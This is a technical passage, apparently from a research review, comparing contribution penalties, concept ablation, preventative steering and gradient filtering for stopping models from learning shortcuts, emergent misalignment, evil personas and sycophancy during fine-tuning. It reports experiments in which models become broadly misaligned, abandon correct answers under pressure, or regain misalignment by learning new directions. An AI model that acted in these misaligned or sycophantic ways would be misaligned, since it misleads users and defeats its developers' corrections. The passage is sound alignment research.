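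Adding enough noise partly fixes this. With a variance of 1, about 16% of the random draws push *b* below 1, and the average squared contribution is 0.075. With a variance of 0.01, practically no draws push *b* below 1. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the activation, has the same limitation.

A real training set also contains examples with *b* below 1, where the slope is 1 and a gradient penalty does act. How much the flat region matters therefore depends on how many examples lie in it, and developers can reduce that number by choosing the score well. Probabilities flatten out when the model is confident. At a logit of 6 the probability is 0.998, and its slope is only about 0.0025. For this reason Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, computed contributions on the logit. They studied a classifier that predicts from hospital notes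 whether a patient will die within 30 days, and used gradient × activation to estimate what would happen if they deleted each SAE feature. On 30 notes, the estimates ranked the features almost exactly as real deletions did, with a rank correlation of 0.976. (They used the estimates only to audit the classifier and not as a penalty.)

The gradient is still useful because activation alone is a weak indicator of a feature's contribution. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) switched off ten SAE features per question on reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly. The model still gave the exact answer 91.8% of the time without the ten most active features, but only 51.2% of the time without the ten features with the largest gradient × activation.

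The penalty also has to use the gradient of the score rather than that of the training loss. Fel and colleagues point out that the loss gradient vanishes whenever a linear model fits its data exactly, even if the model relies only on the unwanted concept.

### How a penalty can reach zero

Training against a gradient requires differentiating that gradient, which double backpropagation does. A forward pass computes the score, and a backward pass from the score to the chosen layer computes the gradient. The software records this backward pass, multiplies the gradient by *v*, squares the result and adds it to the loss. A second backward pass then computes how each weight affects the gradient. Deletion, noise and swapping need only another forward pass through the readout, followed by ordinary training.

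The choice of measure also determines which part of the model the penalty changes. In a readout made of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, the slope depends on the weights and on which units are switched on. A tiny change in the activation almost never switches a unit on or off, so a plain gradient penalty changes the readout but not the encoder. With smoother units, which most language models use, the penalty also has some effect on the encoder.

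Gradient × input is different because *b* is a factor in the penalty. With a linear readout whose weight on the concept is *w*, the penalty on one example is (*bw*)². It falls to zero if *w* does, meaning the readout no longer uses gender, or if *b* does, meaning the encoder no longer represents gender along *v*. Training pushes on both: for Anna, with *b* = 2 and *w* = 0.5, the derivative of the penalty is 2*b*²*w* = 4 with respect to *w* and 2*bw*² = 1 with respect to *b*. Deletion and integrated gradients contain *b* in the same way.

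The same unwanted behaviour can therefore disappear whether the concept stays encoded or is erased. Developers can prevent the penalty from erasing the concept with a stop-gradient, which tells the software to treat *b* as a constant in the backward pass. The penalty's derivative with respect to *b* is then 0, so the penalty changes only the readout. Fel and colleagues multiplied the gradient on *b* by a varying factor, where 0 is a full stop-gradient and 1 is the usual penalty. At small values, the original probe could read the background of the bird photographs as well as after ordinary training. Above a threshold it suddenly could not, and a larger λ lowered that threshold. Even with a stop-gradient, the task loss still trains the encoder, so the concept may move to another direction.

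When the encoder is trainable, the plain-gradient penalty can also fall without reducing the feature's contribution. If *w* shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05 while *b* grows from 2 to 20, the penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, but gender still adds a full point to Anna's score. Normalising the activations limits this by preventing the encoder from making *b* arbitrarily large.

Some other recent penalties depend on the activation but not the readout. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) adds to the loss the squared shift in activations along a safety direction during training, averaged over selected layers. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) addresses emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more generally. It runs the model alongside a frozen copy of the original and penalises chosen SAE features only when they move past the original's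 value in the harmful direction. These penalties would stay at zero if training left *b* unchanged and raised *w* from 0 to 0.5, even though the model had begun to use the concept. They could also rise if training made the model encode the concept more strongly without using it, while a contribution penalty stayed at zero.

### Why the best detector can be the wrong direction

Penalising the direction of the most accurate probe can fail because that direction may differ from the one in which the feature moves the activation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. A water background adds 1 to the first and a land background subtracts 1 from it, while the photograph's brightness adds the same random amount to both. The difference of means points along (1, 0), the direction in which the background moves the activation. The most accurate probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first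 to cancel the brightness, so its direction is (1, −1).

The readout *s* = *z*₁ + *z*₂ has zero slope along the detector's direction, (1, −1), so a penalty on that direction is zero, even though the score changes by 2 whenever the background switches from land to water. The readout *s* = *z*₂ ignores the background but gets a positive penalty. Penalising the slope along (1, 0) instead correctly gives a positive penalty for the first readout and zero for the second.

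Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured this effect in image classifiers. They inserted artificial concepts, such as a timestamp, into the images and compared activations with and without each concept to find the true direction of the change. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, a linear classifier separated the two groups better than the difference of means did, but the difference of means was closer to the true direction. Dreyer and colleagues found a cosine similarity to the true direction of over 0.9 for the difference of means and under 0.6 for the classifiers they tried. The difference of means also gave a more effective penalty.

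Fel and colleagues tested the choice of direction on the bird photographs with a frozen encoder, using gradient × input. Penalising the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background) of about 90%. Penalising the direction of a logistic probe fitted on the same balanced images gave about 80%. Accuracy fell further as they rotated the direction away from the difference of means.

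They also tried a family of directions. Each one maximises the product of how well it predicts the concept and the variance of the activations along it, with the variance raised to a power γ. With γ = 0 the result is a least-squares probe, with γ = 1 it is the difference of means, and with very large γ it is the direction of greatest variance. The least-squares probe did worst, with 61 to 63% accuracy. Accuracy levelled off between γ = 1 and γ = 2 and then declined. For one of the two readouts, γ = 1.5 beat the difference of means by about 1.5 points. So the difference of means is a good choice and easy to compute, but not the uniquely correct one. This comparison covers only one image dataset.

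For the same reason, a penalty on an SAE feature should use the vector that the SAE adds to the activation when the feature is active, not the weights it uses to detect the feature.

Penalising a single direction may also not be enough. In the chest X-ray experiment, penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one, perhaps because drains differ in position and angle, or because the images contained several shortcuts.

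Researchers can test candidate directions in a language model by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations and watching the behaviour. Fel and colleagues computed their best sycophancy direction from replies that also put the agreement or disagreement into words, such as an apology for the mistake. Steering with it could move the share of answers that OLMo changed under pressure to between 0 and 90%, while a random direction lowered the share only to 43%.

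### Refreshing the direction and setting λ

Training can rotate a concept direction, so Dreyer and colleagues froze every layer up to the one where they measured theirs. If the encoder is trainable, developers can instead refresh the direction by passing the same examples through the current model, recomputing the difference of means, and penalising the new direction from then on.

Fel and colleagues refreshed the direction every 100 training steps for the bird classifier. When they waited 5,000 steps, the classifier came to depend on the background again between refreshes. In one 975-step run with OLMo, they refreshed the direction every 10 steps and averaged each new direction with the previous one to smooth out abrupt changes. The right interval depends on how fast the model changes, and therefore on the learning rate.

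If using the concept lowers the task loss on the training data, a finite penalty coefficient λ reduces the model's dependence on the concept without removing it. Suppose a weight of 0.5 on gender fits past hiring decisions best, and the task loss rises by (*w* − 0.5)² at any other weight *w*. Adding λ*w*² moves the best weight to 0.5/(1 + λ), which is 0.25 for λ = 1 and 0.05 for λ = 9.

Developers normally choose a setting like the penalty weight λ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data. This fails if the held-out data contain the same shortcut, because a model that uses the shortcut will then score best. Ross and colleagues suggest increasing λ until the penalty and the task loss are about equally large. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger λ the network did no better than guessing. Dreyer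 and colleagues also saw performance drop beyond a certain penalty strength, and expect strong penalties to do harm when the penalised direction is slightly wrong or overlaps with a useful feature.

Fel and colleagues chose λ using held-out images that showed each bird on both backgrounds, which were the counterexamples the training set lacked. Their method needs some of these images, but far fewer than retraining on balanced data would. For sycophancy, λ values between 0.1 and 1 were enough at all three model sizes they tried, from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

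### Penalties that apply only sometimes

A feature can be a shortcut in one case and good evidence in another. Dreyer and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which a printed timestamp often accompanied one kind of fish, the tench. The timestamp is irrelevant to fish, but the network uses similar features to recognise digital clocks, so they penalised the timestamp's contribution to the tench score only. This preserved accuracy on clocks and similar classes, whereas methods that suppress the timestamp direction for all classes reduced it.

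Fel and colleagues made the penalty depend on the input instead, by multiplying it by a switch:

penalty = mean( Σₖ 1[*g*ₖ > 0] × *c*(*z*, *v*ₖ)² )

Here *g*ₖ is the activity of a context feature, such as an SAE feature for a visible tongue, and *v*ₖ is the direction that the readout should ignore in that context. The switch 1[*g*ₖ > 0] equals 1 when the context feature is active and 0 otherwise. They used this term to train a readout for photographs of a spaniel breed to rely on the dog's tongue when it was visible and on its ears otherwise. No one had to mark tongues or ears in any image, because an SAE trained on the model's activations supplied both the contexts and the ignored directions.

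They checked another rule by covering parts of the images. Under this rule, the golf-ball readout should rely on a watermark if there was one and otherwise on the ball. On images with a watermark, covering it lowered the golf-ball score by about 33%, while covering the ball lowered it by about 6%. On images without one, the readout behaved like one they had trained to rely on the ball.

The encoder was frozen in these experiments, so the context features could not change. With a trainable encoder, the penalty would not directly push a context feature towards zero, because the switch has zero slope on either side of its threshold. But ordinary training could still shift the feature, and the penalty would no longer apply wherever the feature stopped being active.

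## How does a penalty differ from removing the feature, steering it, or filtering the gradient during training?

A contribution penalty adds a term to the loss without intervening in the model's computation. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the unwanted direction from the activations during training, while preventative steering adds it to them. Gradient projection instead removes one component from the weight updates. These interventions end with training, so any lasting protection has to come from what the weights learned or failed to learn.

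### What each method does to a single weight

In the résumé screener example, suppose developers freeze the encoder, the pretrained readout gives gender a weight of 0.2, and a weight of 0.5 best fits past hiring decisions. The table shows the weight each method leaves after long training.

| Training method | What happens during training | Weight on gender afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Updates move the weight to the best fit | 0.5 |
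| Contribution penalty, λ = 9 | The loss rises with the square of the weight | 0.05 |
| Ablation | Every applicant's gender coordinate is 0, so the weight gets no gradient | 0.2 |
| Gradient projection | The coordinate varies as usual, but the software discards the weight's update | 0.2 |
| Steering | Every applicant's coordinate rises by the same amount | 0.5 |

Ablation and gradient projection keep training from increasing the weight, but they don't reduce it below its starting value. The penalty does reduce it below that value, so it can also reduce a bias the model had before fine-tuning.

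During ablation, the rest of the readout adapts to scores without any gender in them. When developers lift the ablation, the old weight of 0.2 affects the scores again, but the rest of the readout hasn't trained alongside it. Gradient projection avoids this mismatch because the old weight contributes to the scores throughout training.

Steering doesn't help here because it raises every score by the same amount. The readout's constant term offsets the increase, and the weight on gender still climbs to 0.5. Steering suits cases where all the training answers display a trait such as flattery and developers want to limit how much of that trait the model learns.

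### Deleting the concept while the model trains

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, introduced the ablation method, known as CAFT. Developers first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record how its activations change. They look for the main directions of change with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, or they look for SAE features. A person or another model reads the texts that activate each candidate most strongly and picks the unwanted ones. The developers then start the fine-tuning again from the original model, and at a few layers replace every activation *h* with

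*h* − *Q* *Q*ᵀ*h*

where the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the unwanted directions. The software differentiates through this step. Later layers therefore never receive the deleted component, and the loss sends no gradient back through it to earlier layers. After training, the developers take the projection out.

The best-known test concerns emergent misalignment, the spread of misbehaviour beyond a narrow training task. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and Mistral Small 24B, on code with security holes. CAFT, ablating directions found by principal component analysis, cut misaligned answers to general questions 18-fold in Qwen and 6-fold in Mistral, and both models still learned to write insecure code. At any given rate of insecure code, the CAFT models were much less misaligned than models trained on fewer examples. Ablating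 random directions also reduced misalignment less than ablating the directions from principal component analysis.

In two further tasks, a shortcut worked on every training example. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun in sentences where gender always matched a stereotype about the person's profession. In the other, it saw two multiple-choice questions at once and had to learn to answer one and ignore the other. Casademunt and colleagues reversed the correlations in the test data. Ordinary fine-tuning failed on the pronouns and on most pairs of questions. CAFT raised accuracy, in some cases from near 0% to near 100%, but it failed on some pairs of questions. One of these pairs combined questions on subject-verb agreement and pronouns, and the researchers had trouble finding features that separated the two. They also warn that a model may get around the projection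 if the chosen directions do not cover the whole concept.

CAFT needs a model that has already learned the unwanted behaviour in order to choose its directions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found such directions in a model before any harmful training. Qwen2.5 14B processed the same response twice, after an instruction describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflects the described character. Four directions per subject area captured this difference, and they overlapped heavily across medicine, finance, sport and code.

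Nadaf then fine-tuned the model to give bad advice while projecting these directions out at three layers. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, whereas projecting out random directions left it at 27.5%. Projecting the directions out only when the model was answering, after ordinary fine-tuning, removed just 36% of the misalignment. So the model needed these directions to become broadly misaligned, but afterwards most of the misaligned behaviour could run through other parts of the network.

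But the model's score for the narrow task, giving bad advice in the subject it had trained on, fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf measured this task with the same alignment ratings used to measure misalignment, so anything that makes all answers better behaved automatically lowers the score. Still, the contrast with Casademunt and colleagues' results makes sense, because a model can write insecure code without a reckless persona, but giving reckless advice may be part of that persona.

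### Adding the trait so that the weights need not learn it

Preventative steering adds *εv* to the activation *h* at one layer throughout training, where *v* is the direction of the unwanted trait and *ε* sets the strength. Developers remove the vector afterwards. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on answers written in an "evil" persona, and a judge model then rated how evil its answers were from 0 to 100. The rating was about 92 without steering, 33 with *ε* = 2 and 2.8 with *ε* = 9. At *ε* = 2, a random vector of the same length as the trait vector hardly helped.

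The protection isn't very selective. Grant and colleagues repeated the training with every evil answer in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still learn. Without steering, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals, compared with 50.8% with steering at *ε* = 2. Stronger steering blocked the capitals as well as the evil behaviour.

It may seem odd that adding a trait during training leaves less of it afterwards. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, explain this with a simple model. Let *a* be the amount of the trait that the weights produce, *a*₀ its starting value, *β* the amount that researchers inject and *t* the amount that the training answers call for. Training then roughly minimises

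(*k*/2)(*a* + *β* − *t*)² + (*ρ*/2)(*a* − *a*₀)²

where *k* is the pressure to fit the answers and *ρ* is the resistance of the weights to change. The minimum is at

*a* = [*k*(*t* − *β*) + *ρa*₀] / (*k* + *ρ*)

If *a*₀ = 0, *t* = 4, *k* = 3 and *ρ* = 1, then *a* ends at 3 without injection. With *β* = 2 it ends at 1.5, because the injection supplies part of what is needed to produce the answers. With *β* = −2 it ends at 4.5, because the weights have to make up for what the injection removes. With *β* = 6 it ends at −1.5, which is below its starting value of 0.

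Wang and colleagues compared sycophantic and independent answers to the same 1,400 requests in three Qwen3.5 base models, with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters, and chose the SAE feature that differed most in each. They then trained each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones while injecting the feature's direction at a positive or negative strength, *β*, and removed the injection before testing. In the largest model, *β* = +5 lowered the share of sycophantic answers by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, from roughly 86% to 33%. Modest negative injections raised it. Averaged over strengths of 1, 2 and 5, the gap between negative and positive injection was 36.8 points in the smallest model, 6.5 in the middle one and 41.0 in the largest. No random direction produced a gap above 15 points. But at higher strengths, random directions in the largest model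 lowered sycophancy as much as the chosen feature or more, and strong injections of any kind could degrade the answers.

The sign of the injection also explains a failure that Nadaf recounts. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. The formula predicts this for a negative *β*, although the result rests on a single training run for each condition.

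### What the gradient shows about steering

Grant and colleagues looked at the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which indicates how training would move each activation. On the evil data, and without steering, it pushed activations towards the evil direction. With the vector added at *ε* = 2, it pushed them away. The reason lies in how the loss depends on the strength of the steering:

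d*L*/d*ε* = Σₜ (∂*L*/∂*h*ₜ) · *v*

The sum runs over the tokens *t*. At low strengths, the model and the vector together produce less evil than the answers contain, so raising *ε* lowers the loss. In these experiments the loss was lowest at about *ε* = 0.75. Beyond that, the vector adds too much of the trait, and training reduces the model's own contribution to compensate.

Preventative steering at *ε* = 2 raised the average loss to 3.97, from 3.70 without steering, and protected better than *ε* = 1. This fits poorly with the common account that the vector "explains away" the trait in the data and leaves the weights less to learn, which would mean a lower loss with the vector in place. The account fits a related method, inoculation prompting, much better. In that method, developers put an instruction to show the trait into the training prompts and remove it later, and this lowered the loss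 to 3.36.

To check that the direction of the push matters, Grant and colleagues changed the gradient itself, without a steering vector. When they forced its component along the evil direction to point away from evil at every layer, the model's evil rating after one pass through the evil data was 0.5 instead of 90.0. Forcing the component towards evil gave a rating of 97.7 even on harmless data. Such forcing soon badly damages a model, and forcing towards evil lowered its coherence from 89 to 31 within that one pass. Deleting the component barely lowered the rating, to 89.6. The model evidently has enough other ways to learn the trait that only a push in the opposite direction outweighs them.

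This makes the steered model different from one trained with ablation. After training with the vector, the model's activations lay further from the evil direction than the original model's, whereas ordinary training moved them closer. The weights had learned to counteract the vector, which is also why steering can reduce a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues first made a model evil and then continued training it on evil data. Its trait score ended 61 points lower with steering than without. Inoculation prompts drawn from a set of three lowered the score by 0.7 points. But a learned shift along one direction need not change what later layers do with that direction, so the old route from the trait to the answer may survive, as it does in an override.

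Steering works unevenly across traits. For hallucination in Qwen2.5 7B, the vector strongly reversed the gradient, but the rating fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) raised the steering strength in steps to 3 in three models, and hallucination stayed at 70% or above in all of them. The models' willingness to help with harmful requests changed much more. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the share that succeeded fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5 7B. Scores on a general knowledge test moved by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths, so a developer who checked only knowledge and the target trait would have missed the change.

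In this case the side effect was welcome, perhaps because the hallucination data had weakened refusals and steering counteracted that. Steering against sycophancy changed refusals only a little, and in different directions depending on the model and the test. Wang and colleagues also found that reducing sycophancy did not reliably increase refusals. In their smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusals of harmful requests fell by 7.1. The benefit was clearer when they added flattery or emotional pressure to the same requests. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers had reduced the largest model's refusals under such pressure by 27.7 points, and a positive injection of 30 recovered about 95% of the loss.

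### Filtering the weight updates

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRASP, a three-step method that needs no labels for the unwanted concept. GRASP relies on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small correction matrix Δ*W* for many of the model's weight matrices.

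1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way, including whatever it picks up by accident.
2. For each correction matrix, compute the pair of unit vectors that accounts for the largest part of the change, its top singular vectors. The vector *r* is the direction that this part of the change reads from, and *u* is the direction it writes to.
3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the original model. At every step, replace the gradient *g* of each correction with *g* − (*u*ᵀ*g* *r*) *u* *r*ᵀ, which removes the part that would rebuild the same change.

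Why should the largest part of the change be the accident and not the task? Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that a persona or a political slant colours every training example in the same way, so its pushes on the weights add up. The task consists of many subtopics that push in different directions. Under these assumptions they prove that the match between the vectors found and the true ones is at least about

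1 − 2*m* / (*s*√*n*)

minus an error that shrinks as the data grow. Here *s* is the average strength of the accidental push, *m* that of the task's consistent push, and *n* the number of independent directions that the task spreads over. If the accidental push is ten times as strong and *n* is 25, the match is at least 0.96. The guarantee disappears if the accidental push is weak or the task is simple. GRASP would then filter out whatever the fine-tuning taught most consistently, which might be the task, so developers should inspect the vectors before using them.

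Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried GRASP on three datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, and financial advice from Reddit in which 70% of posts leaned politically right. The table shows the unwanted effect and, after the semicolon, a measure of how well the model learned the task.

| Dataset and model size | Measures | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ablation during training | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
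| Insecure code, 32 billion | Misaligned coherent answers; vulnerable code | 4.0%; 93.9% | 0.5%; 84.8% | 0.0%; 92.3% |
| Medical advice, 1.5 billion | Misaligned coherent answers; adherence to the training style (0–5) | 2.7%; 2.28 | 1.3%; 2.85 | 0.5%; 2.28 |
| Reddit finance, 1.5 billion | Probability of a right-leaning answer; substance of the advice (0–5) | 0.473; 0.77 | 0.459; 0.87 | 0.397; 0.99 |

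The insecure-code result is the most impressive, because misalignment was still zero after three passes through the data. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues seem to have copied the ablation figures in that row from Casademunt and colleagues, so small differences between the columns mean little. In the other two rows they ran the ablation themselves, using GRASP's own directions. The medical result depends on few answers, about 22 of 800 (2.7%) compared with 4 (0.5%). The political result is only a partial success. Before fine-tuning, the model gave right-leaning answers with a probability of 0.336 and its financial advice scored 1.69, so fine-tuning made the advice much worse and GRASP recovered a little of that loss.

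The weights have nothing to adjust to when developers lift the filter, because the model has used its normal activations throughout training and its corrections hardly contain the filtered component. In one check on the medical model, the component was on average 49 times smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning. But filtering leaves in place whatever the original weights did with the concept, as in the screener with its weight of 0.2. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues intend this, because the pretrained model may need the concept for legitimate purposes.

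### Why some gradient filters do nothing

GRASP's success seems to contradict two other results. Grant and colleagues deleted the evil component from the activation gradient, and it did not help. Nadaf also projected the persona directions out of the weight gradient instead of the activations, and misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the filter.

The most likely explanation is that these filters blocked the wrong direction. Grant and colleagues and Nadaf took their directions from activations, whereas GRASP takes its direction from the weight changes that ordinary fine-tuning had made. Directions found in these two ways can differ a lot. Nadaf found that the persona directions made up 0.3% of the weight change in a finished misaligned model, so training had produced the persona almost entirely by changing the weights in other ways.

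In one comparison, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues kept the gradient filter but took its direction from activations, as the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers. The share of coherent answers that were misaligned was 0.6% after one pass through the insecure-code data and 3.3% after two, close to the 4.0% from ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that the model had learned new directions for the same persona. *BLOCK-EM* reports a similar pattern with its penalty on SAE features, which cut misalignment by up to 95% before prolonged fine-tuning brought it back.

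### A direct comparison

Comparisons by a method's inventors tend to favour the new method, and the most extensive comparison has this problem too. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a method related to preventative steering. They first train a LoRA correction that produces the unwanted trait, keep it attached and frozen while a second correction learns the task, then discard the first. They compared this with CAFT, preventative steering, inoculation prompting and a penalty on changes in the model's outputs for neutral prompts. In each of nine set-ups, the training data combined a wanted trait, such as answering in French, with an unwanted one, such as sycophancy or emergent misalignment.

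On average, preventative steering and inoculation prompting offered the best trade-offs among the existing methods, followed by CAFT and then the output penalty. The new method suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly but also lost more of the wanted one, and two variants of it kept more of the wanted trait at the expense of some suppression. Riché and colleagues chose the best of three versions of steering for each misalignment set-up but did not do this for their own method, which makes the comparison fairer. The confidence intervals are still wide, and the ranking varied between set-ups. When prompts could not reliably elicit the unwanted trait, such as a new cipher or hate speech in a model trained to refuse it, preventative steering worked in two of three set-ups and the new method in all three.

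CAFT may have done badly partly because Riché and colleagues took its directions from their own trait correction and used a language model to select them. Casademunt and colleagues had found that human selection works better. The comparison did not include a contribution penalty, so we don't know how one would rank.

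## Does the penalty suppress the behaviour, and at what cost?

In three experiments, Fel and colleagues trained models on data that favoured an unwanted behaviour, and each time a contribution penalty prevented most of it. The penalised language models did about as well on benchmarks as those trained without the penalty. Fel and colleagues did not measure whether a model that resists baseless objections still accepts good corrections. Two other teams have found that models often get worse at accepting good corrections as they become less sycophantic.

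### Birds and backgrounds

The bird experiment is the cleanest of the three because the researchers controlled the shortcut completely. Their training set had 2,066 birds, with every waterbird on a water background and every landbird on a land background, so a model could fit the labels from the background alone. They tested on 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background, averaged over three training runs.

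They started from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. After ordinary training of the whole network, accuracy on the worst combination, waterbirds on land, was 51.6%. A classifier that looked only at the background would have got all of these wrong, so this one must have used both the bird and the background. The penalties raised accuracy in every set-up:

| What the researchers trained | Where the penalty acted | Worst-group accuracy across the penalties |
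|---|---|---|
| Linear readout only | Last layer | Above 95% |
| Nonlinear readout only | Last layer | Above 94% |
| Whole network | Last layer | 93 to 97.7% |
| Whole network | Block 9, an intermediate layer | 85.9 to 93.8% |

At block 9, gradient × input gave the lowest accuracy and swapping the highest. Accuracy was lower than at the last layer, possibly because the blocks above the penalty can recombine information in ways it does not cover. Fel and colleagues also tried three methods that delete the background's linear signal from the activations. These did about as well as the penalties with a frozen encoder, but worse at block 9 of the trainable network.

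Refreshing the direction raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% before the first refresh to about 95% from then on, in ten runs with gradient × input at the last layer and a refresh every 50 steps. Heat maps also showed an improvement, as the image regions that raised the waterbird score spread over the background after ordinary training but concentrated on the bird after training with a penalty. In some of these runs, though, the penalty also erased the background from the last layer, which was more than the researchers intended.

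### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A chest drain, the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a classifier can find many of the patients by looking for the drain. It would then miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most urgently.

Fel and colleagues trained on data in which a chest drain perfectly predicted a collapsed lung. They took 1,152 X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, one per patient. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and the rest showed neither. They froze an encoder pretrained on X-rays and trained only a linear readout. The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of lung and drain. Ordinary training reached 33.3% accuracy on the worst combination, and training the same readout on balanced data reached 56.0%. Because even balanced training barely beat the 50% expected from guessing, a penalty could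 not be expected to produce a good detector.

Penalising the drain direction, computed from drain labels, closed most of the gap. In a more ambitious test, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 picked the SAE features to penalise, using two different prompts. One prompt explained that every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain, and asked how specifically a feature marked a tube. The other didn't mention drains, and described a spurious cue as anything that is not itself evidence of a collapsed lung but might occur alongside it in a particular dataset.

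With the first prompt, 24 of the 120 features scored at least 8 out of 10. With the second, 38 did, and 18 features were in both groups. The general prompt also identified electrode leads, text burned into the image and image borders. The directions the researchers built from either group contained almost all of the labelled drain direction. Penalising several of these directions at once matched balanced training, and did better with some penalties, including the gradient and gradient × input.

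The claim to have beaten balanced training is weak, because the group has only 25 patients. The gap between 33.3% and 56.0% is fewer than six patients, and the standard error of the 56% score is about ten points. The researchers also needed to know about the drains to build the validation set, which had equal numbers of all four combinations and which they used to choose the penalty strength and the number of directions. Much of the advantage over the labelled drain direction probably came from using up to eight directions instead of one, since eight also beat one when the researchers used the drain labels.

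### Sycophancy that no training example shows

The third experiment concerns a model's habit of abandoning correct answers when challenged. A person could see the shortcuts in the first two experiments by looking at the images, but nobody has managed to find this habit in the training data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer, then objected to each answer with one of 11 challenges, from a mild "Are you sure?" to an order to correct itself. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

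Blank and colleagues found no training pairs in which the preferred answer gave in to the user, which would have been the obvious cause of sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a text search found only 11 in which a user corrected a fact. In those, both answers complied with a reasonable request. A language model acting as judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer in just 10.6% of cases. If anything, the individual pairs trained the model not to be sycophantic.

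The habit came from the difference between the two models that had written the answers. For half of the data, OLMo's developers had taken the preferred answers from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, on the theory that a student learns from the gap in quality. In the test with challenges, the larger model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO in effect trains the student on a reward, and the reward that best explains these pairs is

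ln( *p*(answer from the 32B model) / *p*(answer from the 0.6B model) )

This is high for anything the larger model is relatively more likely to write. That includes giving in to a challenge, even though no training conversation contains a challenge. The student therefore picks up a trait that does not appear in any single pair.

Several results support this account. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate of giving in was 0.6% instead of 35%. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of writers, the log of the ratio of the two writers' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

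It also explains why filtering the training data fails. Blank and colleagues ranked training pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers matched the change in the model's activations. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, removing 60,000 had little effect. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs, less than 30% of the data, were enough to produce the full rise in sycophancy.

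### Holding sycophancy back during DPO

Fel and colleagues used the same model and the same kind of data, and aimed for a model as sycophantic as it was before DPO and as capable as it was after. Lowering the learning rate is a poor way to do this, because the model picks up less sycophancy but also less of everything else, and the results fall along a line between the two models. A useful method has to reduce sycophancy with less loss of capability than this.

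Removing suspicious pairs, penalising individual answers that score high on the sycophancy direction, and inoculation prompting did least well. Preventative steering with the same direction did better. Gradient × input did best and came close to the target, whether or not the researchers refreshed the direction during training. With it, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the average over six benchmarks stayed near the DPO model's, including the gains on mathematical word problems. The penalty thus prevented an increase in sycophancy but did not remove what the model already had.

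The swap and noise penalties failed, although swapping was the best penalty at block 9 on the bird photographs. Fel and colleagues suspect that the failed methods need some trace of the behaviour in the data, while gradient × input and preventative steering strongly change the gradient's direction even without it. They did not test this, but the formulas suggest how it could work. Suppose the sycophancy coordinate *b* is 9.9 in one example and 10.1 in another, and a linear readout gives it a weight of 1. The gradient × input penalty, the average of *b*², is then about 100. Randomly swapping coordinates between the two examples gives an average penalty of only 0.02, because the examples hardly differ.

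A larger λ could make up for the difference in size, but the penalties also push differently on the layers below. Gradient × input pushes *b* towards zero on every example. Swapping only makes the examples more alike, and with a linear readout the noise penalty does not act on *b* at all. In the photographs the background differed from image to image, so swapping had plenty of variation to reduce. In the preference data hardly any answer is sycophantic, so the coordinate may vary too little for swapping to have much effect. This explanation fits Fel and colleagues' observation that the weights changed most in the few blocks just below the penalised layer.

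The penalty also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B. The evidence is weakest for the 32B model, because DPO had made it only a little more sycophantic and the uncertainty was large relative to that increase.

### What the sycophancy experiment leaves open

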